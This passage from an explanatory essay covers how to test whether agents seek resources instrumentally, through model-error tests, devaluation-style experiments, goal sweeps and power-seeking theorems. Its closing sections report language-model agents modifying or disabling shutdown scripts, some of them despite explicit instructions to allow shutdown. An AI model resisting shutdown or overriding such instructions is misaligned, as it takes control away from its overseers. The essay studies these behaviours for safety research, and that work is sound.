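4. To save time, it first treats long blocks of steps as units, discards the blocks that make no difference, and divides the others into smaller blocks.

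In one test with the video game Pong, the screen went blank at 15 moments, and a trained agent's score fell from 21 to 15. The method found that only two of these moments mattered. The first did not affect the score until 64 steps later, so someone looking for errors just before the lost point would have missed it.

Li and colleagues also tested a learned model that generates Pong frames. It overpredicted the agent's return by 0.6 points after 100 steps and by 23.9 after 2,000. In 14 imagined games that had gone wrong within 100 steps, inserting real transitions at an average of 2.7 steps per game was enough to restore the real outcome. Choosing the steps with the largest errors in the predicted image took an average of 6.0, because the most visible errors often don't change the result.

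For a planner that takes resources, the method could show whether the false prediction concerned the resource or something unrelated. Scoring requires only a real episode and a world model that can start from the states in it, not a simulator. But the method divides up the gap between predicted and actual results, so it would miss the error of the robot that underrates its direct route, which has no such gap on the trips it makes.

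### When no simulator exists

Many real robots have no accurate simulator. For these robots, experimenters can force the agent to take the option it rejected and compare the result with its prediction. The robot that underrates its direct route predicts a value of 5.4 for it. If the experimenters send the robot directly to the destination many times, they will find that the route is worth 9.0.

The number of trials needed depends on the question. If the route worked only 60% of the time, six successes in a row would have a probability of 0.6⁶, or about 4.7%, so six are reasonable evidence that the model is wrong. More are needed to show that the battery is useless, because the detour remains the better choice whenever the route works less than 90% of the time. Ruling that out to the same standard takes 29 successes in a row, since 0.9²⁹ is also about 4.7%.

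For shutdown, a forced trial means switching the robot off and on again. A robot whose model predicts that it will stay off forever can then learn that its operators restart it after a minute. An agent that learns during the trials may correct the original error, so experimenters who want to measure that error should save a copy of the model beforehand.

Where forced trials would be dangerous or slow, the experimenters can test the model on real data that they kept out of its training, and they should test the predictions that decided the plan. In the battery example, the robot's choice depends on whether the direct route works more than 90% of the time, but not on the colour of the walls along it. An average over all predictions would include errors about both. Lutter and colleagues found that average prediction error was a poor guide to how well a planner would do. In the ball-and-cup task,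 the planner earned a high reward only with a model that predicted in coarse time steps, although this model's error was ten times that of the models with finer steps. Predicting that the ball couldn't pass through the cup mattered much more than predicting its exact path after a bounce.

The data also have to come from the right situations. Kieto's first model predicted the right number of falling towers on games like those in its training data. On games played by the final agent, it predicted 1.79 times the real number, and after 200 time steps its predictions of the heroes' health were worse than assuming that nothing had changed. Experimenters therefore need recordings of the agent's own games to find what the agent overrates. Those recordings contain little about the options the agent avoids, so experimenters also need recordings of other players or a forced trial.

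### Repairing the model and planning again

Experimenters can correct only the error they suspect, rather than replace the whole model, and let the agent plan or train again. If the agent then leaves the resource alone, that is evidence that the error caused it to take the resource earlier.

Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026), in *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, ran a similar experiment with a humanoid robot that had to grasp a box by its soft handle and lift it. They trained policies entirely inside a model that predicts camera images, itself trained on 16.5 hours of the robot's unstructured play. The policies soon exploited errors in the model. One moved the hand into a lifting pose, and in the model the box jumped into its grasp. Another kept the hand at a distance, and the box slid towards it without being touched.

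Amigo and colleagues ran these policies on the real robot, where the tricks didn't work, and used the recordings to train the model further. They did this seven times, adding 4.4 hours of data in total. In the examples they show, the box no longer moves by itself in the repaired model. A policy trained with their method then lifted the real box in 8 of 10 attempts.

Someone who watched the second policy only in the model would have thought it had a remarkable new way to get hold of objects. The repair shows that this ability came from the model, but it isn't a perfect control. In each round, Amigo and colleagues also retrained the reward predictor from new random weights, so the new reward predictions could have caused later changes in a policy. Their comparison of success rates also doesn't include a policy trained in the unrepaired model, so we can't tell how much the repairs contributed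 to the eight successes.

Kieto's experiment isolates the world model's effect better. Kieto trained two agents in the original model and two in a repaired model, which had learned from the agent's recent games. All four started from the same policy and had the same reward and training procedure. Agents trained in the original model won 49.0% of real games, and those trained in the repaired model won 58.2%, a difference of 9.2 points (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 14.7). An experiment could use the same design to measure how many resources each group gathers.

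*RENEW* (2026) proposes learning the correction from preferences and applying it only to the world model's dynamics, not its reward predictions. Separating the two makes a repair easier to interpret.

If the behaviour continues after experimenters repair the world model, that is weaker evidence against a model error than if it continues after they fully replace the model. They may have missed the relevant error, or the planner may have begun exploiting another, which is presumably why Amigo and colleagues needed several rounds. Repairs based on recordings of the exploiting policy also mainly correct what that policy overrated, so a parcel robot that underrates its direct route will keep fetching batteries however many times the model is repaired this way.

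### Penalising disagreement between models

An experimenter who doesn't know where the errors are can make the planner avoid predictions that seem unreliable. The usual method is to train several models, called an ensemble, on the same data but with different random starting weights. The models tend to agree where they have plenty of data and to differ where they have little. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *COPlanner*, measure the disagreement about action a in state s by the variance of the N models' predictions:

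u(s, a) = Σ (Tₙ(s, a) − μ)² / (N − 1)

Here Tₙ(s, a) is model n's prediction of the next state and μ is the average prediction. The planner maximises its predicted reward minus αu, where α sets the strength of the penalty.

The same formula works for predicted rewards. Suppose five models predict that a delivery with the battery will earn 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30. The average is 20, so the detour looks worth 16.2, but the variance is 62.5. With α = 0.2, the penalty is 12.5 and the detour's value falls to 3.7. If all five predictions for the direct route are the same, that route keeps its value of 9.0 and the robot leaves the useless battery behind.

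If all five models predict 20, the variance is zero and the penalty has no effect. This can easily happen, because the models share their training data and usually their design. If the recordings come from a week when roadworks blocked the direct route on 40% of trips, every model will learn that the route is open on 60% of trips, and all of them will be wrong once the roadworks end.

Lutter and colleagues averaged the predicted rewards of five-model ensembles and concluded that ensembles are "not sufficient to prevent model exploitation". Amigo and colleagues drew eight predictions each from a small model and their large one. The small model's predictions were less accurate but varied much less relative to their errors, and Amigo and colleagues call it "confidently wrong". Each set of eight came from repeatedly sampling one model rather than from an ensemble, but the result also shows that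 predictions can agree without being accurate.

A penalty can also depend on how unfamiliar a predicted transition is, whether or not the models disagree about it. In *Regularizing Model-Based Planning with Energy-Based Models*, Boney, Kannala and Ilin (2019) added such a penalty to a planner that already used an ensemble. On a simulated running-cheetah task, the average return rose from 10,955 to 13,052, though with standard deviations of almost 3,000. They saw no improvement on three tasks with fewer possible movements.

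These penalties have a serious drawback as tests of power-seeking, because a resource that widens an agent's options often leads it to unfamiliar states. Suppose the robot whose direct route really fails 40% of the time has seldom held a battery. Its models predict 4, 8, 10, 12 and 16 for a delivery with one. The average of 10 is correct, but the variance is 20 and the penalty 4, so the detour falls from 8.1 to 4.1, below the direct route's 5.4. The robot stops fetching a battery that helps it, and an experimenter might wrongly conclude that it had fetched the battery because of a model error.

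Spieler and Behnke's results show that caution can suppress good plans. They added a disagreement penalty to two existing planners. In a task where a humanoid reaches for a point with its left hand, one planner's average return fell from 5,037 to 399, and the other's fell from 4,125 to 2,279. In a balancing task, the second planner's return rose from 489 to 778. They calculated disagreement by multiplying the average of several value estimates by their standard deviation. Both grow with the size of the rewards, so the penalty grows with the square of that size. This may be why it lowered returns so much in the reaching task, where they were highest.

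Disagreement between the value estimates was still informative in the running-dog task, where episodes with more disagreement had much lower returns (rank correlations between −0.80 and −0.93). But it is hard to decide how much disagreement to tolerate. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes the same problem in choosing which imagined experience to train on, since a strict limit discards useful experience and a loose one admits states that the model can't predict.

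Wang and colleagues' method can reduce the disagreement itself. Their agent subtracts u when it acts in the model but adds it when it acts in the real environment, so it tries promising options that its models disagree about. The added u is an exploration bonus, so fetching the battery during this stage doesn't show whether the agent is reasoning instrumentally. Once the agent has enough data for its models to agree, the experimenters can remove the bonus and test it again. By then, the models should all predict close to 10 for a delivery with the battery. With or without the penalty, the robot that overrated the battery will leave it behind and the robot that needs it will fetch it. If a robot's models all agree that the direct route works 60% of the time, the robot gets no bonus for trying that route, so the experimenters still have to send it that way.

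## Tests that change the resource's use, the goal or the planning horizon

A planner with accurate predictions may fetch a battery because it helps with deliveries, or because having it earns a reward. Experimenters can find out which by making the battery useless for deliveries and seeing whether the planner still fetches it.

In the usefulness test, the experimenters change the environment so that the resource no longer helps with the task, and leave the reward, the planner and everything else unchanged. For example, they could repair the parcel robot's direct route, which fails 40% of the time, so that it never fails. A robot that fetched the battery only to make deliveries will then take the direct route, provided its world model includes the repair, while one that also earns a reward of 3.6 for the battery will keep fetching it.

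The test also works when the resource is continued operation. Suppose that whenever someone switches the robot off, a second robot delivers the parcel just as quickly, and the first robot's planner scores that delivery as highly as its own. Shutdown then doesn't lower the score. If the robot still drives away from people who approach the switch, the delivery goal doesn't explain why.

### Devaluation experiments with animals

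Psychologists use a similar test to find out whether a rat presses a lever in order to get food. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* describes the usual procedure:

1. Rats learn to press a lever for food pellets, with either moderate or extensive training.
2. The experimenters make the food undesirable to half of the rats, by letting them eat their fill of it or by teaching them an aversion to it. The other rats go through the same procedure with a different food.
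3. All the rats get the lever back, but pressing it no longer delivers anything.

Withholding the pellets keeps the rats from learning anything new about what the lever delivers. If the rats that no longer like the food press less than the others, it must be because they already knew which food the lever used to deliver.

After moderate training, they press less. After extensive training, they no longer respond to the change in the food's value. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* credits this second finding to Adams. Psychologists call pressing goal-directed if it responds to such a change and a habit if it doesn't. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* describes habits as "performed more automatically, without the goal in memory".

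Devaluation makes the goal worthless, whereas the usefulness test keeps the goal but makes the resource useless for reaching it. If experimenters cut the parcel robot's delivery reward to zero, a robot that cares only about deliveries has no reason to take either route, so they learn little from its choice. If they repair the direct route instead, the robot still has a reason to set out, and leaving the battery behind is informative.

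In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn that researchers running animal experiments can mistake goal-directed actions for habits if the food keeps some of its appeal. The parcel robot test could go wrong in the same way. If the repaired route works only 85% of the time, it is worth 7.65, so the detour is still better. Experimenters who believed they had made the battery useless would wrongly look for a hidden reward.

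*Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* guarded against some of these problems by testing each mouse twice, once after it had eaten its fill of the flavour it earned with the lever and once after it had filled up on a different flavour. The experimenters varied the order between mice and checked that the mice had eaten similar amounts both times. Tests on software agents can go further by running identical copies of one agent, one with a useful resource and one with a useless resource.

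Persistence can come from too little training as well as too much. In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, rats ignored devaluation after 2 and 8 training sessions, responded to it after 16, and ignored it again after 31. An artificial agent might likewise ignore a resource's usefulness early in training because it hasn't yet learned what the resource is for. Experimenters should therefore repeat the test at several stages of training.

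### Tracing the path from decision to reward

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives the usefulness test a formal basis. It represents a decision problem as a causal influence diagram, in which arrows show what influences what among the agent's decision, its utility (here, its reward) and the other variables. An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable if it can influence its utility through that variable.

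*Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) gives an approximate criterion. Let U be the agent's utility, X a variable and d a possible decision. The agent can benefit from controlling X, or lose from being unable to, if for some d

U(X_d) ≠ U

The left side is the utility the agent would get if it kept its actual decision and only X changed, to the value X would have had under decision d. For the parcel robot, this means driving the direct route with the battery it would have picked up on the detour. If the route fails 40% of the time without a battery, this raises the robot's expected utility from 5.4 to 9.0. If the route never fails, the expected utility is 9.0 with or without the battery.

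The two sides can differ only if the diagram contains a path from the decision to the variable and another from the variable to the utility. In the parcel robot's diagram, two paths may run through the battery:

- route → battery → delivery → reward
- route → battery → reward

The criterion counts both, so a battery that earns a reward by itself also satisfies it. The usefulness test removes the arrow from the battery to the delivery, and deleting the battery reward removes the arrow from the battery to the reward. If the robot predicts correctly and maximises its reward, it will have no reason to detour for the battery once both arrows are gone.

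Everitt and colleagues' diagrams describe how the environment really works. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) instead defines an agent's intentions using the agent's own causal model, which may be wrong. An agent that intends an outcome also intends any intermediate outcome that it expects to help, so the robot that wrongly believes its direct route is unreliable intends to get the battery as a means. Repairing the route wouldn't change this robot's behavior, because the route never failed. Its continued detours could then be mistaken for the result of a direct reward. Experimenters can avoid this mistake by first running the planner on the true dynamics.

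The same work distinguishes intended outcomes from side effects. A robot surgeon that operates to save a patient does not intend the patient's death, even if the operation causes it. Similarly, a robot might pick up a battery only because the battery lies on its shortest path. The robot would still pick up the battery after the battery became useless, so the test needs a resource that the agent must give something up to acquire.

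### How the agent learns of the change

Experimenters can add the repair to a planner's world model. They also have to retrain any value estimates that the planner learned before the change, as they do after deleting a shaping reward. If the planner then goes straight to the goal, it was fetching the battery because the battery was useful.

Testers can also let the robot discover the repair for itself, but a robot that always takes the detour never drives on the repaired route. Or they can train a new robot on the repaired route from the start. This shows whether the same reward would lead a robot to fetch a useless battery, but not why the old robot fetched it.

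| Robot | After an update to its world model | Learning from its own trips | New robot trained after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful battery | Goes direct | Fetches it until it tries the direct route | Goes direct |
| Rewarded battery | Fetches it | Fetches it | Fetches it |
| Fixed routine, with no world model | Not applicable | Fetches it until further training changes the routine | Goes direct |

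A fixed routine and a reward for the battery produce the same behaviour at first. Training a new robot can distinguish them, because the new robot would learn to fetch a useless battery only if there were a reward for it.

### Keys and chests

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) ran the experiment described earlier, in which an agent that earned rewards only for opening chests kept collecting keys it could no longer use. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. The agent could not learn from the test mazes.

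The agent routinely went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although half of the keys could open nothing. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys it already held, which the game displayed in the top right corner.

Langosco and colleagues say the agent learned to collect as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest that pursuing keys was easier to learn because the agent came across keys more often than it earned a reward. The mazes varied, so the agent could not have reached the keys by memorising a sequence of movements. It had learned to pursue keys as a means to opening chests, and it kept pursuing them when they no longer served that purpose.

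Collecting surplus keys reduces the agent's discounted return only slightly. With its discount factor of 0.999, opening a chest 50 steps later lowers the value of the reward by about 5%. An agent might collect fewer of them if the detours reduced its return more.

The result also depends on the mix of training environments. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) used a similar task with 3 keys and 10 chests in most training mazes, and 10 keys and 3 chests in the rest. With ordinary training, agents overvalued keys unless at least about 10% of the mazes had surplus keys. In a simpler task, a mouse had to learn to seek cheese rather than the dish that usually held it, and it was enough for the two to be apart in 1% of the training mazes.

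The reason is that a mistake in rare situations barely affects the average score. If the best policy scores 1 and the worst 0, a policy that fails completely in 1% of mazes loses only 0.01. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible score may therefore produce such a policy.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried methods that concentrate training on mazes where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. When a program calculated that best score exactly, their most flexible method worked even when surplus keys appeared in only one training maze in 100,000. When the method had to estimate the best score from the agent's own results, it did worse in the keys-and-chests mazes than ordinary training did. Agents rarely scored well by chance in mazes with few chests, so the estimated best score was too low and the shortfall looked smaller than it was.

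Thorstad thinks that agents will misgeneralise less as they become more capable and meet a wider range of environments, and he points out that many of the known examples involve very simple systems. The experiments with surplus keys partly support him, because variety in training helped, but only when it included mazes in which keys were useless. Langosco and colleagues trained their agent on 100,000 different mazes without that kind of variety, and it still hoarded keys.

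An agent that fails the usefulness test may therefore never have been rewarded for the resource. Its value estimates may not settle the matter either. In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, an agent learned to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a level. When they moved the coin, the agent usually ran past it. The agent's value network gave its highest estimates next to the end wall, but when the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. High value estimates for holding keys may likewise not show why an agent collects them.

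### When two causes act at once

Suppose the battery both makes deliveries more reliable and earns a reward of 1 at pickup. Either cause is enough to make the robot take the detour:

| Battery | Direct route | Detour | Detour's advantage | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful, pays 1 | 5.4 | 9.1 | +3.7 | Detour |
| Useful, pays nothing | 5.4 | 8.1 | +2.7 | Detour |
| Useless, pays 1 | 9.0 | 9.1 | +0.1 | Detour |
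| Useless, pays nothing | 9.0 | 8.1 | −0.9 | Direct |

The robot goes direct only when experimenters both make the battery useless and delete the reward. If they make only one of these changes, the robot will still fetch the battery, and they may wrongly conclude that the factor they removed never mattered. They therefore need to test all four combinations, which statisticians call a two-by-two design.

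Here either cause alone can produce the behaviour, whereas the earlier detour required both a stray reward and a model error. A two-by-two design distinguishes these cases because the behaviour appears in three of the four combinations if either cause is sufficient, but in only one if both are necessary. If the experimenters also suspect a model error, they can test each combination with the learned model and again with the true dynamics, for a total of eight conditions.

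Testers can also measure how strongly the robot prefers the detour by adding a penalty for picking up the battery at the depot. If the battery is useful and carries a reward, the robot takes the detour at any penalty below 3.7. Without the reward, the limit falls to 2.7. If the battery is useless but carries the reward, the limit is only 0.1. The reward therefore adds 1 to the robot's preference for the useful battery. Without a penalty, testers would miss this effect, because the robot would fetch the useful battery with or without the reward.

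With trained policies, each combination needs its own group of agents, and all of them have to learn the task.

### Shortening the planning horizon

A useful resource usually pays off later, whereas a direct reward often arrives at once. Experimenters can therefore lower the discount factor and let the planner choose again. As an earlier section showed, a robot with γ = 0.5 ignores a useful battery but still fetches a useless one that pays 3.6. The test is harder to interpret when the direct reward is small, as when the useless battery pays only 1:

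| Discount factor | Useful battery, pays nothing: direct / detour | Useless battery, pays 1: direct / detour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.6 / 0.1 | 1.0 / 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 3.0 / 2.5 | 5.0 / 3.5 |
| 0.7 | 4.2 / 4.9 | 7.0 / 5.9 |
| 0.9 | 5.4 / 8.1 | 9.0 / 9.1 |

At 0.1, the robot leaves the useful battery and takes the useless one, so the test separates the two causes. At 0.5, it takes neither. An experimenter who tried only 0.5 would see the robot ignore the rewarded battery and might wrongly conclude that it had fetched the battery for its usefulness.

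At a discount factor γ of 0.7, the robot fetches only the useful battery, the reverse of the result at 0.1. This happens because the detour delays the delivery by one step, which lowers the discounted return by 10γ(1 − γ). The loss is small when γ is near 0, because the delivery then adds little to the return, and when γ is near 1, because a one-step delay then makes little difference. It peaks at 2.5 when γ is 0.5. A reward above 2.5 therefore makes the robot fetch a useless battery at any discount factor, while a reward of 1 does so only below about 0.11 or above about 0.89. Experimenters should test many discount factors, including very low ones.

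Even then, the test only separates early benefits from late ones. Suppose the useless battery gives a reward of 2 on delivery instead of 1 at pickup. At γ = 0.9 the detour is worth 9.7 and the direct route 9.0, so the robot fetches the battery. At γ = 0.1 the figures are 0.12 and 1.0, so it doesn't. The robot treats this directly rewarded battery much as it would treat a useful one. Conversely, a tool that helps on the next step would look like a direct reward. To interpret the test, experimenters need to know when each reward arrives.

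Lowering the discount factor γ also has no effect on a trained policy that doesn't compare plans. Its developers would have to retrain it with the lower γ, and if γ is very low, the policy might never learn a task whose only reward is distant.

### Changing the goal

If the battery helps with one delivery, fetching it is an instrumental subgoal. To show that this subgoal is convergent, experimenters need a goal sweep, in which they keep the environment fixed, give the agent many different final goals, and record how many lead it to fetch the battery. A planner can replan with each new reward function, but experimenters testing trained policies usually have to train new agents for each goal.

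The goals must not directly reward having the resource. A simple way to generate goals is to draw a random reward for every state, which makes this mistake easy. The agent holds a battery in some of those states, so some of the goals will reward holding it. It is safer to draw rewards that depend only on other things, such as where the parcel ends up.

Researchers have also tried to answer the question mathematically. Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it as follows:

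POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V*(s, γ) is the most reward an agent with reward function R can expect from state s onwards, and E is the average over reward functions drawn from some distribution. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer influence. The factor in front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

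Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. An agent that is switched off stays in one state forever, so its POWER is the average of one such number, or 1/2. An agent that can stay where it is or move to a second state and stay there will choose the better of the two, which is worth 2/3 on average. With nine such states within one step, its POWER is 0.9.

These figures depend on the distribution. If every goal in it rewarded only being switched off, shutdown would have the highest POWER. Turner and colleagues avoid relying on one distribution by proving results about "most" reward functions, meaning that for any reward function, each result holds for most ways of rearranging its rewards among the states. For example, the rewards 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to shutdown and two other permanent states in six ways. Shutdown is the best final state in the two where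 it gets the 3, and a patient agent avoids it in the other four.

Their theorem for all discount factors compares two actions, which might be called left and right. It concludes that right is optimal for at least as many rearrangements as left, under these conditions:

- The environment has finitely many states, and the agent observes the current one and acts optimally.
- The possible futures after going right include a copy of those after going left, meaning that swapping pairs of states turns the left-hand futures into some of the right-hand ones.
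- The agent can reach the states on either side only by choosing that side now.

The proof applies the swap to the rewards. Any reward function that makes left strictly better becomes one that makes right strictly better, so the reward functions that favor left can't outnumber those that favor right.

Exact copies are rare in complicated environments, so Turner and colleagues prove another theorem for agents that maximise average reward over an unlimited future. For these agents, only the states they end up in matter. An agent can't leave a shutdown state, so if it could instead settle permanently in either of two other states, most rearrangements make it optimal to avoid shutdown. In Pac-Man, for instance, most reward functions, counted this way, favour steering away from a nearby ghost, even if they don't resemble the game's score.

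The theorems cover keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. It is only a conjecture that optimal agents will also accumulate resources at others' expense. The action that leads to more POWER isn't always the best one for most goals. POWER is an average, so a few goals with a lot to gain can raise it, whereas the theorems count each rearrangement of a reward function equally. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which seeking POWER is a detour for most reward functions.

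### POWER in grid worlds

In small grid worlds, researchers have calculated POWER by drawing many random reward functions and solving the task for each. On a three-by-three grid, the centre has more POWER than a corner, because every cell is at most two steps from the centre but up to four from a corner.

In a maze, which cells have high POWER depends on the discount factor γ. With γ = 0.01, the agent is short-sighted and benefits from having many options nearby, so POWER is highest at junctions, lower in corridors and lowest at dead ends. All junctions score about the same, regardless of location. With γ = 0.99, the agent is far-sighted and benefits from being close to everything, so POWER is concentrated in a few cells near the middle of the maze. Experiments with two agents suggest that this can lead to conflict, because agents with unrelated goals tended to value the same positions.

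These calculations assume optimal behaviour, so they show which positions would be useful for many goals, but not whether a trained agent would go to them. For a resource such as a battery, experimenters could compare POWER with and without it, then train agents on the same goals and count how many fetch it. If the battery greatly increased POWER but few agents fetched it, that would show that agents often fail to pursue what would help them.

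### Extending the theorems to trained agents

Trained agents are seldom optimal, and their goals aren't random. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) addresses the first problem by showing that power-seeking results can hold for agents that aren't optimal, as long as their way of making decisions is retargetable. Roughly, this means that changing an agent's goal can redirect it towards other outcomes.

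Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, address changes to the goal. They define the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions under which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. That behaviour doesn't constrain the rewards of states the agent never visited, so a goal in the set stays in it when those rewards are rearranged.

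Suppose the agent enters an unfamiliar situation where it can choose to shut down, and its goal makes shutdown the best choice. In Krakovna and Kramar's model, the agent receives the shutdown reward only once but could return to some other state and collect that state's reward repeatedly. Shutdown must therefore have a higher reward than that state. Swapping the two rewards produces a goal that leads the agent to avoid shutdown, because it can collect the higher reward repeatedly by staying on. With n such states there are n possible swaps, so each goal that favours shutdown corresponds to n that don't. At least n/(n + 1) of the goals therefore lead the agent to avoid shutdown, or 90% when n is 9.

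Krakovna and Kramar explicitly assume that the agent learns a goal, that this goal is drawn at random from those compatible with its training, that there are finitely many states and actions, that the discount factor is high, and that the agent can't get from the new situation back to any state it saw in training. They also assume that no reward is negative. This rules out agents like the parcel robot, which switched itself off because every step carried a penalty of 5, so part of the result depends on how Krakovna and Kramar model endings.

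The assumption of a random choice is also doubtful, because Langosco and colleagues suggested a possible reason why the agent that hoarded keys learned that particular goal out of those that fitted its training. If training favours goals that are easy to learn, n/(n + 1) could be far too high. But this agent learned to collect the resource itself, so assuming random selection could also understate the problem.

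### What the theorems predict

Thorstad doubts that counting rearrangements reveals much about real agents. Suppose an agent values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these numbers produces a robber, but it doesn't follow that the agent could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of possible actions increases the number of rearrangements that favour crime without making the agent any more dangerous. Thorstad thinks a capable agent with reasonable training is no more likely to end up with rearranged values than he is.

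Thorstad also imagines replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that the agent will tend to enter it. For example, if rewards are independent random numbers and the agent is patient, it will avoid a single shutdown state in 90% of cases when there are nine permanent alternatives. If a Dreamland of 91 states replaces the shutdown state, the agent will avoid it in only 9% of cases. Thorstad argues that either developers can solve the problem by offering agents a Dreamland, or a sensible agent would regard all sheep-counting as much the same, in which case the number of states is a poor guide to what agents will do.

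Thorstad's objection remains strong even if the number of states isn't arbitrary. A defender of the theorems can reply that the number follows from how the designers encode what the agent observes, so whether Dreamland has 91 states or one is a matter of fact. But this doesn't explain why an agent should value those states as differently as it would under random rewards.

Tarsney criticises the theorems for requiring goals that are discounted sums of rewards, and tries to keep what is right in them while assuming less. In his framework, an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of probabilities for the final outcomes. A random agent is more likely to choose an option that offers everything another does and more. Staying alive is usually such an option, because a living agent can still choose to do nothing.

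Most real choices involve trade-offs, however, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of options in a way that predicts what random agents will choose. In his example, one option lets the agent rule out any single outcome, leaving the rest equally likely. The other lets it make any single outcome three times as likely as each of the others. With ten outcomes, the expected utilities are:

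| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Triple the odds of one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: nine outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, nine worth 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

The easily pleased agent wants protection from the one bad outcome, while the demanding agent wants a better chance of the one good outcome. The two descriptions lead to opposite predictions, even though neither favours any particular outcome in advance.

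Tarsney's results describe what to expect when we know nothing about an agent's goals. He doesn't claim that real agents' goals are anything like random. Thorstad objects, in effect, that we do know something about them, because we know that people trained the agent and roughly what for.

### Choosing the goals for a sweep

The result of a goal sweep also depends on which goals the experimenters include. Suppose the parcel robot serves ten addresses. The direct routes to seven of them work less than 90% of the time, so a battery is worth fetching, and the other three routes never fail. If every address counts equally, the robot fetches a battery for 70% of goals. If 95% of parcels go to the three addresses with reliable routes, it fetches a battery for 5% of deliveries.

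Random rewards are reasonable for checking a theorem about random rewards. To predict what a product will do, the experimenters should instead use tasks that people are likely to give the agent, weighted by how common they are. They should include both easily satisfied and demanding goals, since these can favour different resources. They should also include some goals for which the resource is useless. If the agent collects it even then, something other than its usefulness is probably the cause.

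Testing whether training might instil an unintended goal takes more than random rewards or a list of intended tasks. Experimenters would have to train many agents on varied tasks in varied environments and test each agent in situations new to it. They could then compare how often agents pursue resources that would help with their task with how often they pursue resources that wouldn't.

In each case, it is better to report results separately for each kind of goal than to give a single percentage. In the example with ten addresses, a developer who knows which routes are unreliable can tell when the robot will fetch a battery, but can't tell this from an average of 70%. Experimenters can check their choice of states by splitting one harmless state into several identical ones and running the sweep again. If the result changes much, it depends on how they described the environment, as in Dreamland.

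## The same question about language-model agents that avoid shutdown

A language-model agent is a text-generating model that can also act, for instance by running commands on a computer. In experiments, some of these agents have disabled the mechanism that was about to switch them off. Continued operation is a resource, so the explanations for why a robot seeks batteries also apply here. The agent may need to stay on to finish its task, its training may have rewarded something it gets by staying on, or it may misunderstand its situation.

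The controls work less well for language models. Experimenters can't replace a language model's beliefs with a simulator, or delete a term from its reward and let it plan again. Mostly they change the wording of its instructions, and a few new words can change both the model's task and its beliefs about its situation.

### Sabotaging the shutdown script

In 2025 the safety organisation Palisade Research gave language models a series of simple maths problems to solve on a computer. Partway through, the models received a warning that asking for the next problem would shut the computer down. Nobody had told them to prevent this, but some modified or disabled the shutdown script and carried on. OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before it acts, did so in 79 of the first 100 runs.

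Palisade then told the models to allow themselves to be shut down. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in all of these early tests, but three OpenAI models still sometimes sabotaged the script. One of them, codex-mini, did so in 47% of runs even when told to allow shutdown before the task was finished.

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports the whole series of experiments, with more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes subverted the shutdown. How often a model did so depended on how strong and clear the instruction to allow shutdown was. Some models interfered in up to 97% of trials despite an explicit instruction not to.

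Schlatter and colleagues also found that models were consistently less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's prompt. The system prompt usually comes from an application's developer, and OpenAI trains its models to put the developer's instructions ahead of the user's, so one would expect the opposite.

Palisade also looked for signs of a survival motive. All the models tested resisted shutdown substantially more often when told in the prompt that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again if shut down. This is weaker evidence of a survival motive than it appears, because Palisade thinks the models probably recognised the message as fiction. A model trying only to finish the maths problems would also have more reason to resist a permanent shutdown, since nobody could restart it to finish them.

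### Google DeepMind's controls

Researchers at Google DeepMind built a similar environment and measured how often Gemini 2.5 Pro immediately accepted the shutdown. They ran 1,000 episodes in each condition.

| Condition | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance warning | 7% |
| Advance warning of a possible shutdown, with an instruction to comply | 84% |
| Instruction that shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
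| The same, but the model will also be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Shutdown only after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

The 7% covers only episodes in which Gemini immediately requested the next problem. The DeepMind researchers counted everything else as non-compliance, even if the model only submitted its answers early, saved its work or looked at the shutdown script before giving in. Palisade had counted only successful sabotage, so the other 93% of episodes can't be read as a sabotage rate.

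The researchers also read the reasoning Gemini wrote before it acted. In every non-compliant episode with a warning, it wrote that it had to find a way to complete the task or avoid losing its progress. It also raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the challenge in 89% of those episodes, and in 33% of the non-compliant episodes without a warning.

The warning made non-compliance much rarer. Out of 1,000 episodes, those in which Gemini failed to comply and suspected a puzzle fell from about 307 to about 142, while those in which it failed to comply without voicing this suspicion fell from about 623 to about 18. The percentage rose from 33% to 89% because the warning eliminated nearly all the non-compliance except where Gemini considered that the notice might be a trick.

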